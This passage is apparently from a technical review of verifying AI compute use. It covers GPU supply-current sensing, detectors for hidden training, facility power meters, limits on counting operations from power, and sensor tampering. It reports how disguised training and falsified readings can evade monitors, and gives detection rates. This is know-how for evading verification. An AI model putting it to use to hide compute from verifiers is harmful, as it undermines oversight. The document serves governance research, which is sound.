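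Even with genuine readings, a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent is high for continuous monitoring. The researchers started a new window every 15 seconds, or 240 an hour, so a GPU that never trained a model would have about seven windows wrongly flagged every hour.

### A coil around the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current with equipment that a verifier could own. They put a Rogowski coil, a flexible coil that closes around a cable, on the auxiliary power supply of one Nvidia H200. The coil outputs 50 millivolts per ampere for currents that vary at frequencies between 34 hertz and 30 megahertz. Like an on-chip coil, it does not detect a steady current.

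The researchers recorded 930 traces of five seconds each, at about 10 million samples a second. Of these, 510 captured training, 170 captured inference and 250 captured other computing or an idle GPU. The training and inference traces came from 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training.

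The classifier has two stages. The first separates AI work from other work, and the second separates AI training from inference. The classifier uses 30 features, most of which describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies. None depends on the signal's overall strength, so the classifier does not label work as training just because the current is large.

To test it on unseen models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups and repeatedly fitted the classifier to four groups and tested it on the fifth. It labelled 97 percent of traces correctly. A program that always answered "training" would have been right 54.8 percent of the time, because 510 of the 930 traces were training. The researchers therefore also report a score that gives the three categories equal weight. For one category it is

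F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P is the share of traces given that label that really belong to the category, and R is the share of the category's traces that received the label. The average over the three categories was 0.955, so the high accuracy did not come only from the largest category.

The classifier was still right 94.6 percent of the time when it used 38,000 samples a second instead of about 10 million, so a much cheaper converter might be enough.

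Training is recognisable mainly by the optimizer update, the last of three phases in a training step. In the forward pass the model makes predictions, and in the backward pass the program works out how each parameter should change. The optimizer then applies the changes, which requires reading and rewriting data for every parameter but little arithmetic on each.

As a rough example, suppose a model has 8 billion parameters, and updating each one takes 15 operations and moves 14 bytes to or from memory. The update then moves 112 gigabytes, which takes about 23 milliseconds at the H200's memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. The 120 billion operations take only about 2 milliseconds on the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, so these units are idle for most of the update and the supply current drops. The update, which inference lacks, also gives the signal a larger share of low frequencies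 than the other two phases do.

The inference recordings covered only prefill, in which the model reads a prompt, and not decode, in which it generates a reply one token at a time. Prefill is a sensible comparison with training because it resembles training's forward pass, but a GPU that serves customers also runs decode.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. For each kind, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the recordings for three of the kinds and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a test for the optimizer update raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent in the four models for which the researchers measured the slowdown.

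### A check fitted only to declared work

In November 2026, Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne published *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the first test of a signature check on signals measured outside the chip. He also used a Rogowski coil on the supply of one H200, but made much longer recordings, 23.4 hours in total. The declaration allowed prefill, decode and idling. The GPU ran a small language model with 168 million parameters.

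The check uses an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data. The program describes each five-second window by 25 features. It picks a feature and a cut-off value at random, divides the windows into two groups, and repeats this until each window is alone. An unusual window is usually alone after only a few divisions. After doing this with 500 random trees, the program gives the window a score:

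s = 2^(−h / c)

Here h is the average number of divisions needed to isolate the window, and c is the average for a data set of that size. Typical windows have scores near 0.5, and unusual windows have higher scores.

Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of the windows in separate recordings of declared work would exceed it. This gave a threshold of 0.629, so the check flags a window if the program can isolate it in fewer than about two thirds of the usual number of divisions. In a later test, the check wrongly flagged only 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle windows.

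The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise, although it had been given no examples of training. But the margin was small. Declared work scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and undeclared work from 0.66 to 0.71. The two ranges overlapped only in the first window of each decode recording.

For continuous monitoring, Kimpson calculated a score every second and raised an alarm when it exceeded the threshold in three out of five consecutive windows. He tested this on a day of recordings that included 188 complete episodes of hidden training during declared inference, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. He counted all 188 as detected, including 47 that began when an alarm was already active. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

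The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It occurred during the 8.35 hours when the GPU was idle. The monitor raised none during declared inference, but that lasted only 0.475 hours.

Requiring three flagged windows reduces false alarms less than it would if the windows were independent, because neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds and the same disturbance can push several of them over the threshold. If each idle window had an independent 0.1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of three or more in any five would be about 1 in 100 million, and even one false alarm in 8.35 hours would be very unlikely.

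Kimpson also compared the signature check with classifiers. One fitted to labelled recordings from the same GPU also detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms during the declared inference. Classifiers based on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings were less reliable on his data. One that had learned only undisguised work completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Another that had also learned disguised training detected this run, but labelled all the declared prefill as training. The two studies used different equipment and sampling, which may partly explain why these classifiers were less reliable. A verifier that recorded its examples in one place and monitored GPUs in another would face similar differences.

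The signature check does not require an off-chip sensor, but an on-chip sensor array would need its own recordings of the declared work.

### Why inspectors must witness the recordings

If the reference recordings for a signature check leave out a declared workload, the monitor may flag that work as suspicious. When Kimpson used only decode recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier would notice the problem immediately.

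Other faults in the recordings are not visible in the monitor's output. In another test, part of the reference was missing one of the declared workloads, which made the threshold too high. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier who saw only its output would have thought everything was in order. Training during the reference recording can have the same effect, because the monitor then treats training as normal.

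Inspectors therefore have to witness the recordings and confirm that the operator runs only the declared work. Kimpson compares this with nuclear warhead verification, in which inspectors have to establish that a template is authentic before they compare each warhead with it. Buyers who test chips for Trojans have a similar problem with golden chips.

The verifier should also test the monitor on workloads it knows to be training. This would have exposed the faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training windows, while the working one flagged all of them. But passing such a test does not prove that a monitor works, because some faulty monitors in the study flagged ordinary training but missed hidden training whose signal was closer to that of declared work. Kimpson recommends testing with training that resembles the declared work as closely as the hidden training would.

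A single recording session is not enough for a reliable reference. When the reference came from about four minutes of decode in one session, the check flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days, compared with 11 percent of the remaining windows from the same session. The main reference covered several days and was much more reliable. The study included only five days of decode recordings, so it gives no evidence of how long a reference would stay reliable.

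### Measuring power for a whole data centre

Putting a coil on every GPU would require a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether one power meter for a whole facility could detect training. They used simulated data because they had no access to measurements from a large data centre.

In a large training run, many accelerators each work on their share of a batch, then all of them exchange their adjustments to the model before starting the next batch. Power is high during the calculations and drops during the exchange, about once a second in the simulation. This produces a line near 1 hertz in the spectrum of the facility's power. Scher and Thiergart also list simultaneous changes across many GPUs as a possible sign of training. They cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1, during which the data centre's power draw fluctuated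 by tens of megawatts.

Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm of training changed the power draw of a single A100, an older data-centre GPU, by only about 0.4 percent, because it had no other GPUs to wait for. The signal may therefore be clearer for a large cluster than for a single GPU.

The line's frequency changes over time because a hot chip or a slow network connection can delay every accelerator in the run for minutes or hours. A test for a line at a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of simulated training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 percent when the frequency typically varied by 0.4 hertz.

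The researchers therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a line as it moves. They divided each five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculated a spectrum for each, in steps of 1/16 hertz. The program then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

V = (1/n) × [Σ ln(S_j / M_j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

Here n is the number of frames, S_j is the strength of the signal at the path's frequency in frame j, M_j is the median strength across the search band in that frame, and k_j is the index of the frequency step. A line ten times as strong as the median adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the score in each frame. Moving by one frequency step subtracts 1. The program can therefore follow a strong line as it drifts, but jumping between random peaks adds little to the score.

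With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent because the readings were too far apart to follow the rhythm.

Most disguises had little effect on the results. The most effective one hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows. But training runs last for days or months, so a verifier can combine the evidence from many windows. For each window, the researchers calculated p, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and converted it to

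e = 1 / (2 × √p)

They multiplied the values of e over time and raised an alarm when the product exceeded 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five such windows in a row are enough to raise the alarm. A window with p = 1 halves the product. Without training, e averages about 1. If the training-free windows are also independent, the chance of the product ever reaching 1,000 is at most 0.1 percent, however long the verifier watches.

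In simulations of the most effective disguise, this test detected 87 percent of the runs within a day. Longer monitoring would probably not have caught most of the rest. In a separate experiment with a very small model, the disguise required 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a large model.

The method detects a regular rhythm, which can have causes other than training. Some non-AI programs repeat a cycle of about a second, and so can inference on large batches of prompts. The A100's power control produced a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz. The simulation may also make the task look easier or harder than it is. Its model of training power follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the model of inference power themselves and did not compare it with recordings. A real test would need a power meter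 at a facility with many GPUs, and the team says it has planned such a study.

### What an alarm means

An alarm from a signature check means that a GPU's signal did not match the declared work, which does not prove that the operator trained a model. In Kimpson's test, undeclared non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that did all the calculations of training but discarded the updates, leaving the model unchanged.

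Hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all scored in the same narrow range, so a higher score is not stronger evidence of training, and inspectors could not use the scores to decide which alarms to investigate first.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but is not itself a finding that a country has broken its obligations. After an alarm, inspectors would need other evidence, such as logs or code, to find out whether the operator had made a mistake in the declaration or had a legitimate reason to run something else. Even if they confirmed that the GPU had been used for training, they would still have to establish how much training it did, which they could not tell from the current alone.

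### How many alarms inspectors would face

At a rate of one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or more than 270,000 a day. If each took an inspector ten minutes to resolve, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be at work at any time.

The true number could be much lower or higher, because the estimate comes from a single alarm. The table shows the range, assuming that alarms occur independently and that every GPU behaves like the one in the test.

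| Basis of the estimate | False alarms per GPU-hour | False alarms per hour on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm in 8.8 hours | 0.11 | about 11,000 |
| Lower end of the 95% range | 0.003 | about 290 |
| Upper end of the 95% range | 0.63 | about 63,000 |
| Upper bound for inference alone, from no alarms in 0.475 hours | 6.3 | about 630,000 |

The last row matters most for a busy data centre. Kimpson's only false alarm came from an idle GPU, but the half hour of inference was too short to rule out several false alarms an hour.

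A monitor that raised no more than ten false alarms a day across 100,000 GPUs would average at most one per GPU every 240,000 hours, or about 27 years. Researchers would need about 720,000 GPU-hours of declared work without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor was this reliable. That would take 82 years on one GPU, but only about seven hours on 100,000. A large trial at a data centre could therefore settle the question quickly if the inspectors knew what all the GPUs were running.

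A facility meter would raise far fewer alarms because one meter covers many GPUs. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, 3 of 2,000 facilities without a hidden training run caused a false alarm in a day. But inspectors could not tell from the alarm which GPUs to examine, and real facilities may differ from the simulated ones in ways that cause more false alarms.

### One GPU and three declared workloads

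Both studies with a coil used a single H200 NVL hosted by the company Amodo Design, so neither shows whether recordings from one H200 are valid for another. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that classifiers can work across GPU types, but those classifiers used the built-in counters. Their largest machines also had only eight GPUs, while developers train the largest models on many thousands.

The models were also small. Kimpson's had 168 million parameters, and the largest in Gargiulo and Kulp's study had 21 billion. GPUs that share a bigger model spend part of their time exchanging data, which would change the current in each supply cable during both training and inference. Neither study tested whether one coil could monitor several GPUs at once.

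The signature check may be the harder method to scale because inspectors have to record every declared workload. Kimpson's three workloads came from one model. A cloud company may serve dozens of models, with prompts that vary in length and arrive at irregular times, and may change its software every week. If it served 50 models and each required separate recordings of prefill and decode at five levels of demand, inspectors would have to witness 500 recordings and repeat some of them after each update. A single reference may be able to cover many similar workloads, as one detector did for the three in this study, but nobody has tested how many. A broader reference could also make the check less sensitive, since hidden training would be more likely to resemble a permitted signal.

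The results on disguised training are provisional too. Kimpson tested disguises that did not adapt to his detector, and he did not test the kind that had caused the most trouble for the earlier classifiers. A government with its own engineers could try many more disguises. All these tests also assume that the operator does not tamper with the sensor or its readings.

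## Why a physical reading does not fix the amount of compute

A monitor that detects training from a GPU's supply current does not measure how much training took place, yet rules such as the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations depend on that amount. A busier chip usually draws more power, but a number of operations estimated from a power reading would be very uncertain, because the energy a GPU uses per operation can vary by a factor of about 25.

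*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the basic method of estimating compute from power, which is to measure a chip's power over time, work out the energy used, and multiply it by the operations the chip performs per joule. The paper suggests that the error could be small for a known workload, but warns that the operations per joule depend on many conditions. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how large the error could be if the operator wanted to hide work.

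### Power, energy and operations

Their model of a chip's power draw is

P = r × F + P₀

where P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation in joules, and P₀ is the power for everything else, such as leakage current and cooling. A verifier who knew r and P₀ could solve for F, but a meter measures only P. Twice as many operations at half the energy each would give the same reading.

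The energy per operation is

r = α × C × V² / N

where C is the capacitance of the chip's logic, α is the share of it that switches in one clock cycle, V is the supply voltage, and N is the number of operations the chip completes per cycle. The number format affects C and N, because multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. The data affects α, because a wire that keeps the same value does not switch. The clock speed is missing from the formula because a faster clock increases the switching and the operations equally. But a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which raises r.

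### Measurements on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an Nvidia A100 with five number formats, six kinds of data and two ways of storing the data. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ operations, about 17 billion at the size they used, so they knew the exact number of operations. They divided the energy reading from the GPU's built-in counter by this number.

The lowest result was 0.786 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), for 8-bit integers that were all zero. The highest was 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers chosen so that as many bits as possible change from one number to the next.

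| What varies | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Data values | 1.88 | Measured |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5 | Estimated |
| Where the data is stored | 1.04 | Measured |

The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, close to the full measured range of 24.8. The researchers had no permission to set the clock, so they estimated the effect of voltage by assuming it varies by 10 percent either way, which gives (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. Storage mattered little because matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. They expect storage to matter more when memory speed limits the work, which *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* says happens during decode.

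Suppose a verifier knows that a chip used 100 joules for computing, with P₀ already subtracted. That is enough energy for about 5 trillion 32-bit operations at 19.5 picojoules each, or 127 trillion 8-bit operations at 0.786 picojoules each. Timing might not distinguish the two cases either, since at the A100's advertised top speeds the 32-bit operations would take about 0.26 seconds and the 8-bit ones about 0.20.

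Other researchers have also found that power depends on the data. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, changed only the values in a matrix multiplication on an A100 and found that power differed by up to 67 percent. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes later tests in which the values changed the power by almost 40 percent. Those tests used mainly an A100, with some repeated on an H100 and two other GPUs. In the main tests, the average running time stayed the same to within about a microsecond.

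The A100 figures may not hold for newer chips, which offer more number formats. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 7,700 trillion operations per second on a B200 with 4-bit numbers, four times its speed with 16-bit numbers. On another GPU of the same generation, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) recorded about 17 watts in a test with 4-bit numbers and 46 watts with 8-bit numbers.

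A rule must also specify which operations count. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes a way to multiply 32-bit matrices by splitting each number into 16-bit parts. On a GB200, this method took less than half as long as direct 32-bit multiplication for large matrices and delivered about 40 percent more useful work per joule, although the chip performed several 16-bit multiplications for each 32-bit one. Kimpson and colleagues count the operations the hardware performs, in whatever format it uses.

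### How much work a power reading can miss

Kimpson and colleagues express the uncertainty as a bound, β. It is the largest amount of undeclared work that a power trace cannot exclude, as a share of the machine's declared capacity:

β = C_hidden / C_max

C_hidden is the largest number of undeclared operations consistent with the reading. C_max is the number of operations the machine could perform in the same period at top speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the verifier cannot rule out undeclared work equal to a tenth of C_max. β can exceed 1 because undeclared work may use a faster format. For example, an A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but 624 trillion on 8-bit integers.

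Time limits C_hidden, since undeclared work has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Energy limits it too:

C_hidden ≤ (ΔE_dec + ΔE₀) / r_min

ΔE_dec is the difference between the most and the least energy the declared work could have used, ΔE₀ is the same difference for the overhead, and r_min is the least energy an additional operation can take. The verifier cannot treat energy within these ranges as evidence of undeclared work, because an honest operator might have used it.

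For declared work in a 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The idle GPU drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had done just before. An additional 8-bit operation took as little as 0.51 picojoules. The 0.786 picojoules given above is higher because it includes a share of the idle power. With these values, β is 1.16 in the worst case, so the verifier could not rule out an amount of undeclared work somewhat larger than the most the machine could have done in the declared format.

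The figure of 1.16 already assumes that the verifier can confirm the declared work and its number format by other means. But it combines the least favourable value of every quantity, which perhaps no real workload can reach all at once. In a separate experiment, the researchers confirmed that a power reading can miss undeclared work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for their setup therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

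A power reading can still rule out some amounts of compute. At the lowest energy per operation in the test, 10²⁵ operations on A100s would take about 2.2 gigawatt-hours, so a site that used much less could hardly have performed them on A100s. Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing a data centre's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips to look for undeclared ones.

### What narrows the bound

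Kimpson and colleagues calculated how β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | β |
|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the operator's clock speed and voltage | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work uses at least as much energy per operation as a tested part of a language model | 0.071 |
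| The overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Fixing the number format of the declared work removes the largest source of variation in its energy. Re-running the work on the real data then measures how much energy it takes. The β of 0.34 assumes that this measurement holds for the operator's chip to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. With an uncertainty of 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54. Measurements on several A100s agreed to within 2 or 3 percent, but other chip models, firmware or cooling could make a larger difference.

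Re-running the work helps very little, and β stays near 1, if the verifier does not know the operator's clock speed and voltage. The chip could report its clock speed, the facility could lock it, or an antenna might pick it up from outside. The verifier could then look up the voltage in the chip model's table of voltages for different clock speeds. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of the three methods is ready for use.

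The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the operator. The researchers ran part of the language model Pythia-6.9B on real text with 8-bit integers and found that each additional operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times the 0.51 picojoules they measured for operations on zeros, which compute nothing useful. They do not claim that all useful work needs this much energy. Assuming instead that undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers, as frontier training very probably does, would lower the first value in the table from 1.16 to 0.66.

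Even the strictest value, 0.059, would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for a cluster that could perform 10²⁶ in some period, if the same share applied to it. That is more than half the European threshold. But the experiments covered only single A100s, and the researchers have no version of the bound for many chips that share power and cooling. They also used the GPU's own energy counter. An external meter would also register losses in power conversion and cooling, which would widen the bound.

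### Recomputation and network records

Operators can count operations more directly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud provider can calculate a customer's total from the provider's logs, using the same hardware-based formula as Epoch AI. Counters on the chip can supply one input to that formula, the share of the chip's top speed that it reached. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) points out that nearly all the arithmetic in AI work runs on a GPU's tensor cores, its units for matrix multiplication, so their activity alone gives a good estimate. But all these numbers come from the operator's own systems.

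Recorded network traffic is a different source of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would calculate short digital fingerprints, called hashes, of the data passing through and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the data. Later the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would re-run the declared work and check whether it produced the recorded output. If the operator altered the data in the meantime, the hashes would no longer match.

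A verifier can use this evidence to count the declared operations without relying on energy measurements. Suppose the records contain a prompt of 5,400 tokens and a reply of 600, and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter for each token, the request took about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

The check is most reliable if recomputation gives exactly the same output, which is difficult on GPUs. A processor rounds its results, so the order of addition can change the last digits. *Hawkeye* (2026) found that tensor cores of the H100's generation add 16 products in one stage, while those of the A100's generation add them in two stages.

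Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, nevertheless used a program on ordinary processors to reproduce, bit for bit, the intermediate results that four types of Nvidia GPU produced in parts of a 4-billion-parameter model. The method requires the operator to record the GPU type, the model's parameters, how the GPUs shared the work, the software versions and the batch size (how many requests the GPU handled together). Batch size often affects the rounding, so recomputation may also reveal that the operator misreported the batch size.

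The verifier only needs to check a sample. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, recomputing 3,200 randomly chosen sequences would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya's experiments covered only inference. For training, *OVIG* (2026) explains that exact replay is hard to deploy in systems optimised for speed. *SciCheck* (2026) instead allows for small rounding differences. The developer records hashes of the model's parameters at regular intervals during training. The verifier then re-runs randomly chosen segments and measures how far the results are from the recorded parameters, relative to how much the parameters changed during the segment.

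Network records make it harder to get the results of undeclared work out of the data centre, but they do not rule out such work taking place inside. Cankaya and colleagues therefore call for separate checks of how busy the hardware was. They have not yet tested their device. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests simulating how fully the declared work would occupy the hardware and comparing this with the hardware's actual output. A power meter could add to this comparison by putting an upper limit on how much undeclared work the chips could have done.

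### What should carry over to a magnetic reading

Kimpson and colleagues measured energy, but most of their argument should also apply to magnetic sensors. A magnetic field is proportional to the current that produces it, and the current equals the power divided by the voltage, so number format and data values should affect the field much as they affect the power.

Voltage may matter somewhat less, because the charge per operation at the chip's own supply voltage is r / V, which is proportional to V rather than V². A voltage variation of 10 percent either way would then change the reading by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.5. But a coil does not detect steady current, so a verifier would also need another type of sensor to measure the total.

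Maia and colleagues identified neural networks from the field of a GPU's power cable and found that data values did not affect their signal. That may not hold for an A100. The voltage in a power cable is nearly constant, so a 67 percent difference in the GPU's power should also appear in the cable's current. Their method also relied on large changes between operations and did not need to measure the total accurately.

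Magnetic sensing might help most by revealing the clock speed. The coils on the encryption chip picked up strong signals at multiples of its clock frequency. If coils on a GPU also revealed its clock speed, the verifier could work out the voltage, and re-running the declared work could be much more useful. Nobody has tested this on an accelerator with built-in coils, and a changing clock may cause problems, as it did for the antenna that Horvath and colleagues placed near an RTX 4090.

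It is also unknown whether spatial detail would help. On the A100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic runs on general-purpose units, while the other four formats in the test run on tensor cores. Sensors that could distinguish these units might rule out the format that uses the most energy, but they could not tell 8-bit from 16-bit work by position alone. The units are also close together. In the small Jetson GPU that Horvath and colleagues studied, each multiprocessor has four sections, each with its own tensor core.

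*CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) reports a somewhat encouraging result from a magnetic probe scan of another small Jetson chip. At several places on the chip, the signal revealed the structure of a neural network. The work does not include a count of operations. A direct test would compare counts estimated from several positions with the true number, while varying the number format, the data and the clock speed.

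## When the chip's owner may tamper with the sensor

Designers of Trojan detectors usually assume that the chip's owner wants the sensor to work. A company that buys chips for its own products will suffer if a Trojan leaks its keys, so it has good reason to keep the detector running. A verifier of compute use cannot assume this, because the operator owns the accelerators, keeps them in its own building for years, and may want to hide some of their work.

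| | Trojan detection | Verification of compute use |
|---|---|---|
| Who is honest | The chip's owner | The verifier; the operator may be, but the check cannot rely on it |
| Who may cheat | A supplier of circuit blocks, or the factory | The operator, perhaps with a government's help |
| Who holds the chip | The owner | The operator |
| Who reads the sensor | The owner, or a security firm working for the owner | The verifier |
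| When the cheat has access | During design and manufacture | Throughout the chip's working life |

### What the sensor array resists

Wang and colleagues describe the Programmable Sensor Array as resilient to tampering. They consider two adversaries, a malicious supplier of circuit blocks and a malicious factory.

The supplier has little opportunity to interfere with the sensor. Engineers add the coils to the two top metal layers after converting the design into logic gates, and keep them separate from the main circuit. Wang and colleagues conclude that nothing a supplier hides in an earlier design file can compromise the coil array.

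The factory makes the coils, so it could alter them. Wang and colleagues argue that changing a structure with both digital and analog parts is difficult, and that a disabled array would fail the post-manufacture test because it would not return the expected values. Designers could also take a chip apart and inspect its top two layers, which is relatively easy because their wires are thick. Alternatively, they could have a second, trusted factory make those layers.

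None of this covers an owner with lasting physical access. A test after manufacture shows only that the array worked on that day. Taking a sample chip apart shows how the factory built the coils, but not what has happened to other chips since they reached a data centre. The argument also covers only the coils and switches, while much of the read path lies outside the chip.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone with physical access to the chip might steal its secrets through side channels, and say this is possible with or without the array. They do not discuss an owner who wants the array to give false readings. That omission is reasonable for Trojan detection, since the owner would only be deceiving itself.

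### From the coil to the verifier

A reading passes through several steps between the coil and the verifier, and a fault or falsification at any of them can change the result. The verifier first has to trust that the coil is intact and that the switches have connected the right one, so that a reading labelled "sensor 10" comes from sensor 10. The array's test values could help, but only if the verifier can request them throughout the chip's life.

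The coil's voltage then leaves the chip through two pins and enters an amplifier on the circuit board. The verifier can't tell where an analog voltage came from and therefore has to trust every wire and contact along the way. The amplifier's gain also has to be stable, because a 10 percent change in gain changes every reading by 10 percent.

Next, a converter turns the voltage into numbers at regular intervals, and the verifier relies on the converter's clock. If the clock runs 1 percent slow, the 48 megahertz spectral line that revealed the Trojans appears at about 48.5 megahertz. If a time stamp is wrong, the verifier would match the reading with the wrong job in the declaration.

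Firmware then processes the numbers. Wang and colleagues recommend sending out only processed data, which would help protect the chip user's secrets. But a verifier who receives only processed data has to trust the firmware that produced it, and cannot later reanalyze the raw signal with a better method.

The results still have to reach the verifier, probably through the operator's computers and network. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's built-in counters. They found no tamper-evident usage monitoring in current commercial GPUs, including the H100. Nvidia's confidential computing mode protects a customer's data and code while the GPU is using them, but the company does not claim that the mode withstands advanced physical attacks.

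Finally, the verifier compares the reading with reference recordings, which are only as reliable as the inspectors who watched them being made.

The small measuring board that Wang and colleagues suggest would shorten this path, because a trusted facility would make the board and it would send its measurements to a security firm. This would work well if the owner wanted the board to stay in place. In a data centre, the verifier would also have to make sure that the board stayed connected to the right chip and that nobody had altered it.

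### Why a better classifier cannot repair a false reading

A classifier's only input is the sensor reading. If a false reading is identical to one that declared work would produce, no classifier can distinguish the two, however much data its designers used.

When false readings follow the same pattern as honest ones, a check flags them only at its false-alarm rate. If Kimpson's signature check received readings that matched honest decode in every respect, it would flag about 0.6 percent of them, its false-alarm rate for decode, whatever the GPU was doing. A check with a lower false-alarm rate would flag even fewer of these readings.

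Poorly falsified readings might still look odd enough to raise an alarm. The GPU monitoring tests described earlier don't show how often this would happen, because the researchers disguised the GPU's work but did not falsify the readings.

A second measurement is more useful than a better classifier if it reaches the verifier by a different route. For example, Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's reported power with a smart plug's reading. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues more generally that deceiving a verifier who has several independent sources requires falsifying all of them. Two sensors that report through the same computer are not independent in this sense.

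### What a signature adds

A digital signature would protect part of the read path. In the compute accounting that O'Gara and colleagues propose, a security module in the chip signs each reading, and the verifier receives the matching public key before measurements begin. If anyone changes a digit after signing, the signature no longer matches.

The operator's computers and network could then carry the reading without the verifier having to trust them. If the module also numbered the readings and included a fresh random number from the verifier, the verifier could detect missing readings and old ones presented as new.

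A signature does not protect a reading from tampering before it is signed, because the signing module signs whatever number it receives. If a module on a separate board signed the readings, the verifier would still have to trust the pins, wires and amplifier that carry the signal to the module.

Moving the amplifier, converter and security module onto the accelerator would shorten the unprotected part but not remove it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that designers must protect both the components inside a chip and the data passing between them. The verifier also has to trust that the module's key has stayed secret.

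### Timing the GPU instead

Monfared and colleagues studied a way to check how busy a GPU is without trusting any sensor. The verifier sends the GPU tasks and times the answers, which should arrive late if the GPU is busy with other work. Some tasks keep many cores busy at once, some must be done one step at a time, and some are large matrix multiplications for the tensor cores. Another test uses the speed of memory access to check whether data is in the GPU's own memory.

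The verifier repeats the task many times and accepts the result if

T ≤ 1 / λ

where T is the average time per task, after subtracting a fixed allowance for communication, and λ is the lowest acceptable number of tasks per second. If the GPU has to complete one task every two seconds, λ is 0.5 and the average may not exceed two seconds.

Monfared and colleagues designed the method for the hardest of four cases, in which the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. They describe the results as rough indicators, not proof. The verifier can tell from a late answer that the GPU is doing other work, but not whether that work is training. The tasks also take time and electricity that an honest operator would rather use for its own work.

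### Sensors in the chip and probes outside it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares verification features built into accelerators with separate verification devices. The built-in features it covers are digital, such as secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved firmware. These features can record which code and data the chip used. Devices outside the chip have to infer its activity from measurements, which leaves more room for error.

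Sensing from inside the chip gives a better view, but it relies on the same chip to do the operator's work and report on it. The security features built into such chips have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies.

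A magnetic coil in the chip would depend on the chip it monitors, as a digital feature does, and the verifier would still have to infer the work from a physical signal, as with an outside probe. The accelerator's own counters are better suited to counting operations, so a coil may be most useful for checking those counters, if the coil has a separate read path.

| | Coils in the accelerator | Verifier-owned probe outside it |
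|---|---|---|
| What they measure | Currents at different places on the die | Total current in a cable, or the field outside the package |
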